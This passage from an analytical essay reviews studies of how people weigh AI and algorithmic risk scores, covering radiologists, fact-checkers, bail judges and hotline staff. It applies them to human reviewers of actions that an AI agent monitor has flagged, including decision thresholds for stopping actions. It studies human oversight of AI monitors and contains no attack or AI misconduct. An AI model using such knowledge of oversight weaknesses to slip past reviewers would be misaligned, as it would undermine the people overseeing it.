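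Compression toward the base rate would also produce a weight of 0.26 on the AI's evidence. One radiologist might read 0.95 as only "fairly likely", while another might take it as exactly 0.95 but discount it because it came from a machine. Both would barely change their estimates, and the equation would give them the same *b*. The study can't separate the two explanations because nobody asked the radiologists, before they looked at the X-ray, what they took the number to mean.

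Another reason for caution about extreme scores is that the estimate of 0.26 mostly describes how radiologists respond to low and middling scores, so applying it to an action that a monitor has scored at 0.98 is extrapolation. The AI gave few patients a score above 0.8, too few to measure anyone's accuracy there with confidence. The researchers also replaced every probability above 0.95 with 0.95 and every one below 0.05 with 0.05 before fitting the equation, because the log odds of 0 and 1 are infinite. A score of 0.99 therefore counted as 0.95, and a radiologist who went from 0.95 to 0.99 counted as not having moved.

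The weights also describe an average radiologist, and individual estimates varied. With the AI, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) examined how these radiologists differed from the rest, using the same public data but counting 15 findings instead of two. Average accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation.

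That last result suggests that overconfidence matters for professionals too, but it isn't very firm. When Martin measured calibration in ten confidence bands instead of as one overall gap, the association could have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

### Counting the same evidence twice

The radiologists' second error explains why middling scores did harm. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so if a shadow has already made the radiologist suspicious, an AI score raised by the same shadow adds little information. The radiologist should respond only to what the score adds to their own reading.

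Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 0.40, while the AI gives 0.30. If both are relying only on the shadow, these are two readings of the same evidence, and a sensible answer lies between them. But 0.30 is well above the base rate, so by itself it is evidence for the finding. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence and gives it full weight will reach 0.72. With weights of 0.26 and 0.88, the answer is about 0.50, still higher than either reading.

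The real radiologists did much the same. When the AI's score was between 0.2 and 0.6, their average probability was higher with the AI than without it, although correct use of the score would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect and tested for it by comparing three versions of the equation. In the version that fitted best, by a wide margin, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

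They also grouped the assessments by how ignoring the overlap would affect them. In 22.5% of assessments, it would push the radiologist in the wrong direction. In this group, seeing the AI's prediction increased the average error by 0.042, while correct updating would have reduced it by 0.085. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would push the radiologist in the right direction, but no further than was justified. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced the average error in this group by 0.095. In the remaining assessments, ignoring the overlap could in theory help or hurt, and the error rose by 0.032.

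Because of the overlap, someone who weighed the evidence correctly would often give the AI's stand-alone evidence a weight below 1, so not all of the gap between 0.26 and 1 is a mistake. In the version of the equation that counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's opinion, the weight on the AI is 0.53. Radiologists still clearly under-respond by this measure, but their response is about half as strong as Bayes' rule requires, rather than about a quarter. This version fit the data much less well.

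A reviewer who reads the same record the monitor scored is in a similar position. If an odd command already contributed to the score, the reviewer shouldn't count it again. Monitor scores rarely come with an explanation of which evidence produced them, so reviewers may find the overlap hard to judge even if they know it exists.

### Fact-checkers and the accuracy curve

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an experiment in which the scores were calibrated by construction. In the first stage, conducted in July 2024, 1,501 US adults each judged 30 statements drawn from a database of nearly 42,000. Annotators had written the statements using Wikipedia, and 65.4% were true. Participants could search the web.

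The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model at the time but far behind current ones. It had no internet access. The researchers calculated a raw score for each statement from the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "true" and "false" as the next word. They then sorted the raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

The experiment did more than most to keep participants from misreading the scores. The researchers told participants that the scores were calibrated and checked that they understood. After each answer, participants saw the correct answer beside the AI's score and their own. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20.

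The researchers summarised the results with an accuracy curve, *V*(*x*), which is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated score of *x*. A person who ignored everything except the score would call a statement true whenever *x* was above 0.5, and would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. At some of the points that the researchers reported, the comparison looks like this:

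| Score shown | Participants' accuracy, *V*(*x*) | Accuracy from following the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Participants were more accurate than the score when it was uncertain, because they could look things up. When the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they were less accurate than if they had followed it, because they were wrong more often than right when they overruled the AI. Over all statements, participants were right 73.5% of the time, and they would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the score.

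The researchers repeated the experiment that September with 2,000 new participants and found a similar curve. Accuracy with the score was about one percentage point lower, at 72.3%, but the difference between the two curves could easily have been chance (p = 0.28).

People who do worse than a score they can see must be giving it too little weight. But *V*(*x*) measures only whether each answer fell on the right side of 0.5, so the curve would look the same whether participants undervalued the AI or overvalued themselves. It also doesn't show whether they took 0.81 to mean something closer to 0.7.

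### Less effort when the score is confident

Participants also worked less when the AI's confidence was high. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 1 than on one with a score of 0.5, and were less likely to look anything up.

Part of that difference might arise because statements with confident scores are easier to judge. The second stage helps rule this out, because participants judged some statements without an AI score, knowing only the overall share that were true. Seeing the score saved an average of 7.0 seconds on statements the AI scored above 0.75, 4.4 seconds on those below 0.25, and only 1.0 second on those in between. Across all statements, participants used outside sources in about 69% of cases without the score and 63% with it.

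Searching less makes sense when a reliable score has nearly settled the question, but it is risky if people keep trusting their own impression without checking it. Some participants seem to have done this. Their stated probabilities were least accurate when they reported using no outside source.

Even so, the reduced effort did little harm to participants' own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants' opinions would have been right without any help from the score. Seeing the score lowered that figure by only 0.1 percentage points on average. The drop was 2.7 points for scores below 0.25, which were rare and so may have changed participants' minds more. However, reduced effort may do less harm in fact-checking than in other tasks, because one web search often settles whether a claim is true. A reviewer who skims an agent's long record could miss much more.

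### Reports that were too extreme

The fact-checkers' answers were too extreme, whereas compression should have made them cluster too close to the middle. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

Mistakes in the database explain some of this, but probably not most of it. The researchers checked 50 statements, disagreed with three of the labels, and couldn't find enough information to decide on three others. Random error is a more serious worry. These percentages are calculated by grouping cases by people's answers, and Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that this can make random error look like overconfidence.

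The researchers went further and tried to separate overconfidence from neglect of the AI. This took three steps:

1. They used the statements that people had judged without a score to work out how much their opinions were really worth. If statements rated 0.9 were true 70% of the time, for example, an opinion of 0.9 would be worth 0.7.
2. They assumed that people with a score form opinions of the same quality, after allowing for effort and for the type of statement. They could then match opinions with final answers by rank. At each AI score, the person whose opinion ranked higher than 80% of the others should also give a final answer higher than 80% of the others. This shows how people turn an opinion and a score into an answer.
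3. They compared the result with Bayes' rule, corrected one error at a time and recalculated how often people would be right.

Correcting overconfidence added 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, and correcting automation neglect added 0.1. Following Bayes' rule completely would have added 2.2. So participants responded by nearly the right amount to changes in the AI's score, but far too strongly to their own hunches.

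This is the best available evidence on how people use a calibrated score, and it mostly counts against compression. However, the researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, though they planned most of the others. Their method also assumes that the same opinion and the same score always lead to the same answer, so it ignores random slips. If someone means to say 0.7 but drags the slider to 0.9, the method counts the difference as overconfidence. Some of the 1.7 points may therefore be due to carelessness.

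### One case with both sets of weights

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the two-weight equation to the fact-checkers and got a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on the participant's own opinion. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 and 0.88.

Suppose that a case is equally likely to be positive or negative beforehand, and that the AI's evidence is independent of the reviewer's. The AI gives 0.95, which is 2.94 in log odds. The reviewer thought 0.3, which is −0.85. Bayes' rule adds the two to get 2.10, a probability of 0.89. The radiologists' weights give

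$$0.26 \times 2.94 + 0.88 \times (-0.85) \approx 0.02$$

which is a probability of 0.505, almost a coin toss. The fact-checkers' weights give

$$0.8 \times 2.94 + 1.6 \times (-0.85) \approx 1.00$$

which is 0.73. The table adds a reviewer with no opinion and one who already leaned the same way as the AI:

| Reviewer's own view | Bayes' rule | Radiologists' weights | Fact-checkers' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
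| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.505 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.987 | 0.88 | 0.990 |

Of the results here, the middle row comes closest to testing only how people read the score. With the radiologists' weights, a score of 0.95 shrinks to 0.68. With the fact-checkers' weights, it shrinks only to 0.91. That is slightly less shrinkage than in the card experiment, where people answered about 0.88 when the evidence supported a probability of 0.95.

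In the bottom row, the reviewer and the AI agree, so the answer should be more extreme than either view. The radiologists' weights give 0.88, which is lower than the AI's score, while the fact-checkers' weights give an answer that is slightly too extreme. Making the fact-checkers' answers more extreme would therefore improve the one in the top row but worsen the one in the bottom row. The radiologists' answers are too low in all three rows.

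The weights also determine when a reviewer will overrule the AI. If the answer must be yes or no and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then under Bayes' rule a reviewer should overrule a score of 0.95 only when their own probability is below 0.05. With the fact-checkers' weights, a reviewer would overrule that score when their own probability is below about 0.19, and with the radiologists' weights, below about 0.30.

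Only the ratio of the weights matters for that decision. Someone with weights of 0.4 and 0.8 would make the same choices as the fact-checkers but state much more moderate probabilities. A company therefore can't tell which problem it has from a log of its reviewers' decisions.

For a real X-ray, the correct answer would usually be a little less extreme than the one in the table's second column, because the radiologists' evidence overlapped with the AI's.

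### Why the two groups differ

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in many other ways. The fact-checkers knew that the AI's scores were calibrated and saw the correct answer after each of their own. Their evidence also overlapped less with the AI's. The correlation between the AI's scores and people's unaided opinions was only 0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones.

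The studies also measured people's own opinions differently. The fact-checkers' weight of 1.6 applies to opinions that the researchers had first recalibrated, so it reflects any overconfidence. The radiologists' weight of 0.88 applies to the probabilities they stated without the AI. A weight near 1 shows that they largely stuck to those opinions, but doesn't by itself show that the opinions were accurate enough to justify doing so. The researchers in the radiology study repeated the analysis with recalibrated opinions and report that the results held, which makes the difference in measurement a less likely explanation.

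#### Doctors and an unfamiliar test

A newer study of professionals supports part of the suggestion. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care doctors about made-up patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative test result, and estimated it again. Some saw a result from a dipstick, a strip that tests urine, and others saw one from a hypothetical AI tool with the same stated accuracy.

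The dipstick result moved the doctors' probabilities by an average of 18.5 percentage points, while the AI's prediction moved them by 10.9, or 41% less. The doctors responded readily to the dipstick, so they must have discounted the AI because it was unfamiliar, not because they distrusted all outside evidence.

The doctors also responded too little to the AI's negative results. The AI and the dipstick both detected 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of healthy patients, so a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three. Doctors with the dipstick allowed for this difference. Those with the AI responded about correctly to positive results but treated negative ones as if they were only equally informative. Huang and colleagues argue that a general tendency to compress strong evidence can't easily explain this, because it should have affected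 responses to the dipstick too.

In a further test, the researchers told some doctors that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. These doctors revised their estimates almost as much in response to the two results together as doctors who believed the results were independent. The radiologists made the same error with overlapping information, but here the screen explicitly stated the overlap.

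The doctors varied in how much they used the AI. About 34% of those with the AI changed their probabilities by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. If people who review AI scores are similar, a low average weight on the score might come from a minority who ignore it and a majority who use it fairly well, and a correction designed for the average reviewer would then suit very few of them.

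Distrust of this kind may fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. This doesn't show that they became more accurate, and the flags came without probabilities. Still, reviewers who have used a monitor for two years may weight it quite differently from people using one for the first time in an experiment.

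#### Amateurs guessing ages

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information people see), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 amateurs to estimate, from 160 photographs of faces, the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then labeled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answers.

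Like the fact-checkers, these participants were overconfident. Their most common first answers were probabilities from 96% to 100%, yet only 61.8% of first answers were on the right side of 50%. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants improved to 66.2% after seeing its probabilities, so they too would have done better by following it.

How far participants moved their estimates depended on where they started. Those who were nearly certain barely moved when the AI agreed with them, but moved a long way when it disagreed. Participants who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less (2.5% on average) raised it to 31.8% when the AI disagreed, while those who had started just below 50% raised it by only about 8 points.

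Bayes' rule implies nearly the reverse. Given how often the AI was right, hearing "Over 21" should multiply the odds by about 2.8, which would move someone from 2.5% to roughly 7%, or from 45% to roughly 69%. If we take the extreme opinions at face value, participants who held them moved too far, while participants with moderate opinions didn't move far enough. The large moves may still have been sensible, because many people who said 2.5% had no good reason to be so sure.

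This is a problem for the two-weight equation. With fixed weights, it predicts small changes near the ends of the probability scale and larger ones in the middle. Kovach and colleagues found that it predicted new answers less well than two other rules. In one, people move a fixed fraction of the way toward some typical belief that fits the recommendation. In the other, they move part of the way toward the closest belief to their own that fits the recommendation.

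The equation may work better for numerical scores than for recommendations that give only a direction. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to the radiologists' data, the boundary between yes and no was in nearly the same place as under the equation. The weights of 0.26 and 0.8 are still best treated as averages over the cases in each experiment, not as fixed traits of radiologists or amateurs.

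Half of the participants who judged faces also learned how accurate the AI was, including how often it was right about people over and under 21. At the end, they estimated its accuracy somewhat better than the other half did, but both halves had revised their answers in almost the same way.

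## Professionals who review risk scores at work

People who use risk scores at work often overrule them, and in two of the three workplaces compared below they overrule high-risk scores more often than low-risk ones. Compression could produce that pattern, but none of these professionals saw a calibrated probability, and the researchers recorded their decisions, not how likely they thought the outcome was. Reviewers often have their own information or a different aim, and some seem to fear blame. Where the data suggest a reason for an override, it is usually one of these rather than a misread score.

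### How often reviewers overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended jail until trial for the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, and release for everyone else.

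*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing staff a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, the software labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The sample has 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, all cases where staff had a real choice.

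The third workplace is the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham followed, where an AI flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans, about 63,000 of them from after the hospitals began using the AI.

The table shows how often reviewers overruled each kind of result. The last two columns show how often they would have overruled it if they had released, investigated or diagnosed the same number of people but ignored the result.

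| Workplace | High-risk results overruled | Low-risk results overruled | High-risk, if unrelated | Low-risk, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail court | 54% | 12% | 83% | 17% |
| Child-protection hotline | 34% | about 30% (lowest scores) | 55% | 45% |
| Lung scans | 16% | 3% | 90% | 10% |

The last two columns explain much of the lopsidedness. Judges in this city release 83% of defendants, so even if they ignored the algorithm, they would overrule a much larger share of its recommendations to detain than of its recommendations to release. Hotline staff investigate about 45% of reports, and they overrule high and low scores almost equally often.

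When a condition is rare, even a perfect reviewer would reject a larger share of flags than of all-clears. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI catches 90 of them but also flags 18 healthy patients. A perfect radiologist would reject 18 of the 108 flags (17%) and overrule 10 of the 892 all-clears (1%). The real figures, 16% and 3%, are not far from these. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common as a share of all scans, at 1.7% and 1.6%.

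The scores clearly influenced decisions. In the bail court, release rates fell by about 14 percentage points at the exact score where the recommendation switched from release to detain. At the hotline, staff had investigated 58% of the cases that would have earned the mandatory label before the tool existed, and they investigated 71% afterwards. The total number of investigations depends on the county's resources and hardly changed, so staff must have dropped other cases, mostly ones with low and moderate scores. The biggest changes came at very high and very low scores, which is hard to reconcile with staff reading those scores as close to the middle. (The supervisor rule probably explains some of the change at the top.)

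### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers can't tell whether an override was a mistake without knowing how the case turned out, and the decision often makes that impossible to observe. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the judge was right to detain them. This is called the selective-labels problem, where outcomes are available only for cases that reviewers decided in a certain way.

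The problem also makes it hard to check whether the scores are calibrated. Judges released 54% of the defendants who scored 6 for new arrest. Figures from Angelova and colleagues imply that about 29% of those released later missed court or were arrested again, compared with about 14% of other released defendants. Nobody knows what the detained 46% would have done. The true rate for a score of 6 could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if none of them would have missed court or been arrested again, to 62%, if all of them would have.

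The top score on the scale may mean only a 29% chance of misconduct, which is far from an extreme probability. A judge who releases a defendant with that score may therefore be reading it correctly.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes by using the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases roughly at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more than others. The researchers fitted a line to the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. They repeated this for the defendants below each score cut-off to estimate how the algorithm would perform at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that differences in leniency did not affect the comparison. Without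 the random assignment, the data would have been compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

With it, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, although that estimate is imprecise (a standard error of 14 points). The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or only missed court dates, so the judges' views about which kind of misconduct matters more don't seem to explain them.

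Compression alone can't explain this loss of accuracy. A judge who read every score as less extreme, but considered nothing else, would still rank defendants in the same order as the algorithm. At any given release rate, that judge would release the same people and have the same misconduct rate. The judges did worse because they changed the order. Compression might have contributed to this, since a judge who takes the score less seriously can give other considerations more weight.

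The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores, so a reviewer's override rate is a poor measure of how good their overrides are. The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The worse judges gave more weight to a missing phone number or an out-of-state address, which predict little, and less weight to warnings from court staff, such as a threat to a victim, which predict more. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they cut their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 points over the next few shifts, while the better judges hardly changed theirs.

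### Other aims and the fear of blame

The law allows bail judges in that city to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges also have other aims, so they can reject a recommendation even when they fully accept the prediction behind it.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for nonviolent offenders statewide in 2002. Defendants who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

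Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so they receive higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4. Judges may have believed the high scores but cared about something else, which could look like disbelief in data that showed only scores and sentences. The 2024 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper likewise describes the judges' departures as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives".

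Kentucky provides clearer evidence that decisions can change while the predictions stay the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail cases there from 2011 to 2013. A court officer phoned the judge to describe each case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, but the share of these defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%.

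The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of that rise may have come from judges who hadn't been hearing them before. Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the high-risk cutoff.

Before the law, judges demanded money or ordered detention for about 40% of defendants with a score of 0 out of 24. The recommendation cut that figure by roughly 15 percentage points, even though it must already have been obvious that these defendants were low-risk. This suggests that disbelief in low scores doesn't fully explain the judges' earlier decisions.

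Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the official recommendation can deflect blame onto it if a released defendant commits a crime. Judges may also have followed the recommendation for convenience, since they now had to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Elections provide another test, because they change how closely the public watches a judge without changing what a score means. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. This fits Stevenson and Doleac's interviews, in which judges said that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than detaining someone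 who wouldn't have reoffended.

### Staff who saw the wrong scores

A software fault at the Allegheny hotline made sensible behaviour look like compression. The database sometimes returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the tool calculated the score from incomplete information. Most of the errors were small, but some were large. Staff could still read the correct history in the county's files, and they knew what the caller had said. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been.

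Staff decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all cases labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those given that label by mistake.

A graph of these decisions against the displayed scores would have a shallow slope, with surprisingly many investigations at low scores and surprisingly few at high scores. Compression would look the same, but here staff were right not to follow the scores too closely. Among the investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

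Staff may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores, since judging each report partly on the call and the files would have produced much the same figures. They did less well when the score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they showed no clear tendency to investigate those cases less often, so they may have deferred too much to scores that were too high.

Some evidence suggests that the tool improved decisions. The share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% before its launch to 21% afterwards. But this measure has the selective labels problem too, because social workers don't visit families whose reports staff have set aside. Opening a case is also a professional's judgment, not proof that a child was in danger.

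These staff had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who start once such a tool is in place would do as well. The same doubt applies to anyone who has a risk score from the start when learning to review AI agents.

### When people follow the score too far

People can also give a score too much weight, which is called automation bias. Two online experiments with members of the public used COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. In the first, 225 people judged 40 real defendants from a county in Florida. They were right 54.2% of the time without the COMPAS score and 51.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying it.

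In the second experiment, one group saw scores that the experimenters had lowered by up to three points, and the other saw scores raised by up to three. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second rated the same defendants at 5.96. The experimenters attributed this to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration, people spun a rigged wheel and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those whose wheel stopped at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those whose wheel stopped at 65 guessed 45%.

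Unlike the number a wheel lands on, a risk score is evidence, so people who trust COMPAS should change their answers when the score changes. The experiment shows that people are unlikely to catch a wrong score, but it doesn't show that they gave the score too much weight. Anchoring and compression can also occur together. By the experimenters' measure, the gap between the two groups' ratings averaged 57% of the gap between the scores, so people's ratings moved with the scores but only about half as far.

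Professionals also follow wrong numbers. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that when someone miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines, the error affected the sentence the judge imposed.

Automation bias might explain why radiologists in the hospital study went from rejecting 30% of the AI's flags to rejecting 12%. But they might also have learned from their patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or worried about liability if they rejected a flag and the patient did have a clot. Goldsmith-Pinkham leaves all three possibilities open. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after radiologists started using the AI, so there is no sign of serious harm, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the AI's effect.

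Radiologists also varied widely around the average. In the first year, those who disagreed most with the AI rejected about 65% of its flags. That fell to 30% by the second year but was back to about 50% by the fifth, so if automation bias was developing, it didn't affect everyone.

Follow-up scans might show whether the radiologist or the AI was right, but only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had one within 30 days. Among the returning patients whose AI flag had been rejected by a radiologist, 31% had a clot on the second scan according to both the radiologist and the AI. The published percentages suggest that this group contained only about 26 people, and patients who come back for another scan are probably sicker than those who don't. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI missed, 54% of second scans showed no clot according to either. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the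 treatment may have worked.

The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to look at the AI's evidence. The groups that did this least (for 8% of alerts) and most (45%) both rejected about 19% of flags, while a group in between rejected 9%. Radiologists with the same agreement rate may therefore differ greatly in how much they check.

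## When a compressed score changes the decision

Compression changes a decision only when the true score and the reviewer's reading of it fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Misreading 0.98 as 0.875, for example, does no harm if the action should be stopped at either probability. The harm from compression therefore depends on where the threshold lies, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

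### Finding the threshold from the costs

Suppose that allowing a harmful action costs *M* and stopping a harmless one costs *S*. If an action has probability *p* of being harmful, allowing it has an expected cost of *pM*, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. Stopping is better when

$$pM > (1-p)S, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{S}{S+M} = \frac{1}{1+M/S}$$

If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping an action is a 1/51 probability of harm, or about 0.0196. The reviewer should therefore stop an action that is 98% likely to be harmless, because its 2% chance of harm is above the threshold.

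The same rule appears in *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for improving predicted probabilities. In medicine it goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to find how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

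According to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), doctors often act at probabilities far from the ones this formula recommends. The paper suggests this is partly because people don't weigh the harms of treatment and of disease equally. Reviewers may also weigh harms unequally. If a reviewer minds needless stops twice as much as the company does, the cost ratio falls from 50 to 25 and the threshold rises to 1/26, or about 0.038.

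### One bias, two kinds of mistake

With the threshold at 0.0196, a reviewer who halves every score's distance from the pivot in log odds (β = 0.5) can wrongly stop an action or wrongly allow one. If the pivot is 0.5, the reviewer reads a score of 0.001 as about 0.031 and stops an action that is almost certainly harmless. If the pivot is 0.01, the reviewer reads 0.03 as about 0.017 and allows an action that should have been stopped.

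Solving the compression formula for the score that the reviewer reads as exactly the threshold shows which other decisions change:

| Cost of a miss relative to a needless stop | Correct threshold | Reviewer stops above (pivot 0.5) | Reviewer stops above (pivot 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.0196 | 0.0004 | 0.038 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| One-ninth | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.9999 |

Compression causes false alarms when the threshold is below the pivot and misses when it is above. When the threshold equals the pivot, compression changes no decisions. In the first row, a reviewer with a pivot of 0.5 wrongly stops actions scored between 0.0004 and 0.0196, and one with a pivot of 0.01 wrongly allows those between 0.0196 and 0.038. Both make the right decision about every other score, however badly they misread it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues,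 2025) makes the same point about models, that a miscalibrated score can still support the best decision if it is on the correct side of the threshold.

The last row would apply if, for example, stopping an agent meant shutting down a payment system, while the suspected harm was only wasted computing time. Neither reviewer would act in that case, even with a score of 0.98.

The reviewer with a pivot of 0.01 acts almost the same as one who reads scores perfectly but minds needless stops twice as much, because both stop actions with scores above about 0.038. Better training in reading scores would help only the first reviewer.

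The two mistakes also differ in how much loss they cause. Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 50. Among 10,000 actions scored 0.001, about ten are harmful, so stopping all 10,000 prevents a loss of 500 but causes a loss of 9,990. Among 1,000 actions scored 0.03, about 30 are harmful, so allowing all 1,000 causes a loss of 1,500, while stopping them would have caused a loss of 970. The extra loss per action is smaller in the second case because 0.03 is close to the threshold, where the two choices are almost equally good.

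If reviewers see only actions scored 0.7 or higher, they see none of these scores, and compression alone would not bring a score of 0.7 down to 0.0196 with either pivot. Compression can still change the decision once they read the record. Suppose the monitor gives an action 0.7, and the reviewer then finds an authorisation that the monitor couldn't see and that is 100 times as likely for a harmless action as for a harmful one. The correct probability falls to 0.023, which is still above 0.0196, so the reviewer should stop the action. A reviewer who had first compressed the score toward 0.5 would arrive at 0.015 and allow it.

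### Ranking survives compression, up to a point

Many review decisions depend on the order of the cases, not on a threshold. A team with time for 50 cases a day might take the 50 that look worst. Uniform compression does no harm here because, as with the bail judges, it leaves the cases in the same order. For the same reason, it doesn't affect the accuracy measure from the radiology experiment, which is the chance that a positive case gets a higher probability than a negative one. Flores and colleagues criticise that measure because it ignores whether the probabilities are right.

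One example is a score that predicts whether intensive care patients will die in hospital. It ranked patients by risk more accurately among African American patients than among white patients. But its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. The data included too few African American patients to draw firm conclusions about this score, but the example shows that a score can rank patients well and still give them poor probabilities.

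Random error does change the order. If a reviewer's readings of two risk scores, 0.98 and 0.90, are each off by 2 units of log odds, independently and with equal chance of being too high or too low, the reviewer will rank the less dangerous action as more dangerous a quarter of the time. Random error can also look like compression, so a company that knows only that its reviewers' average estimates are too moderate can't tell whether they rank actions correctly.

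Even uniform compression can change the order of actions in two situations. The first is when several reviewers feed the same queue. A reviewer with a pivot of 0.5 reads a score of 0.10 as 0.25, while one with a pivot of 0.01 reads 0.50 as 0.09, so the safer action goes first. The second is when reviewers add their own evidence. Suppose one action has a score of 0.98 and nothing further in its record, while another has a score of 0.90 and a clue that triples the odds of harm. The correct odds of harm are 49 to 1 for the first action and 27 to 1 for the second. After compression toward 0.5, they are 7 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the reviewer wrongly ranks the second action as riskier.

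### Following the monitor too rarely, or in the wrong cases

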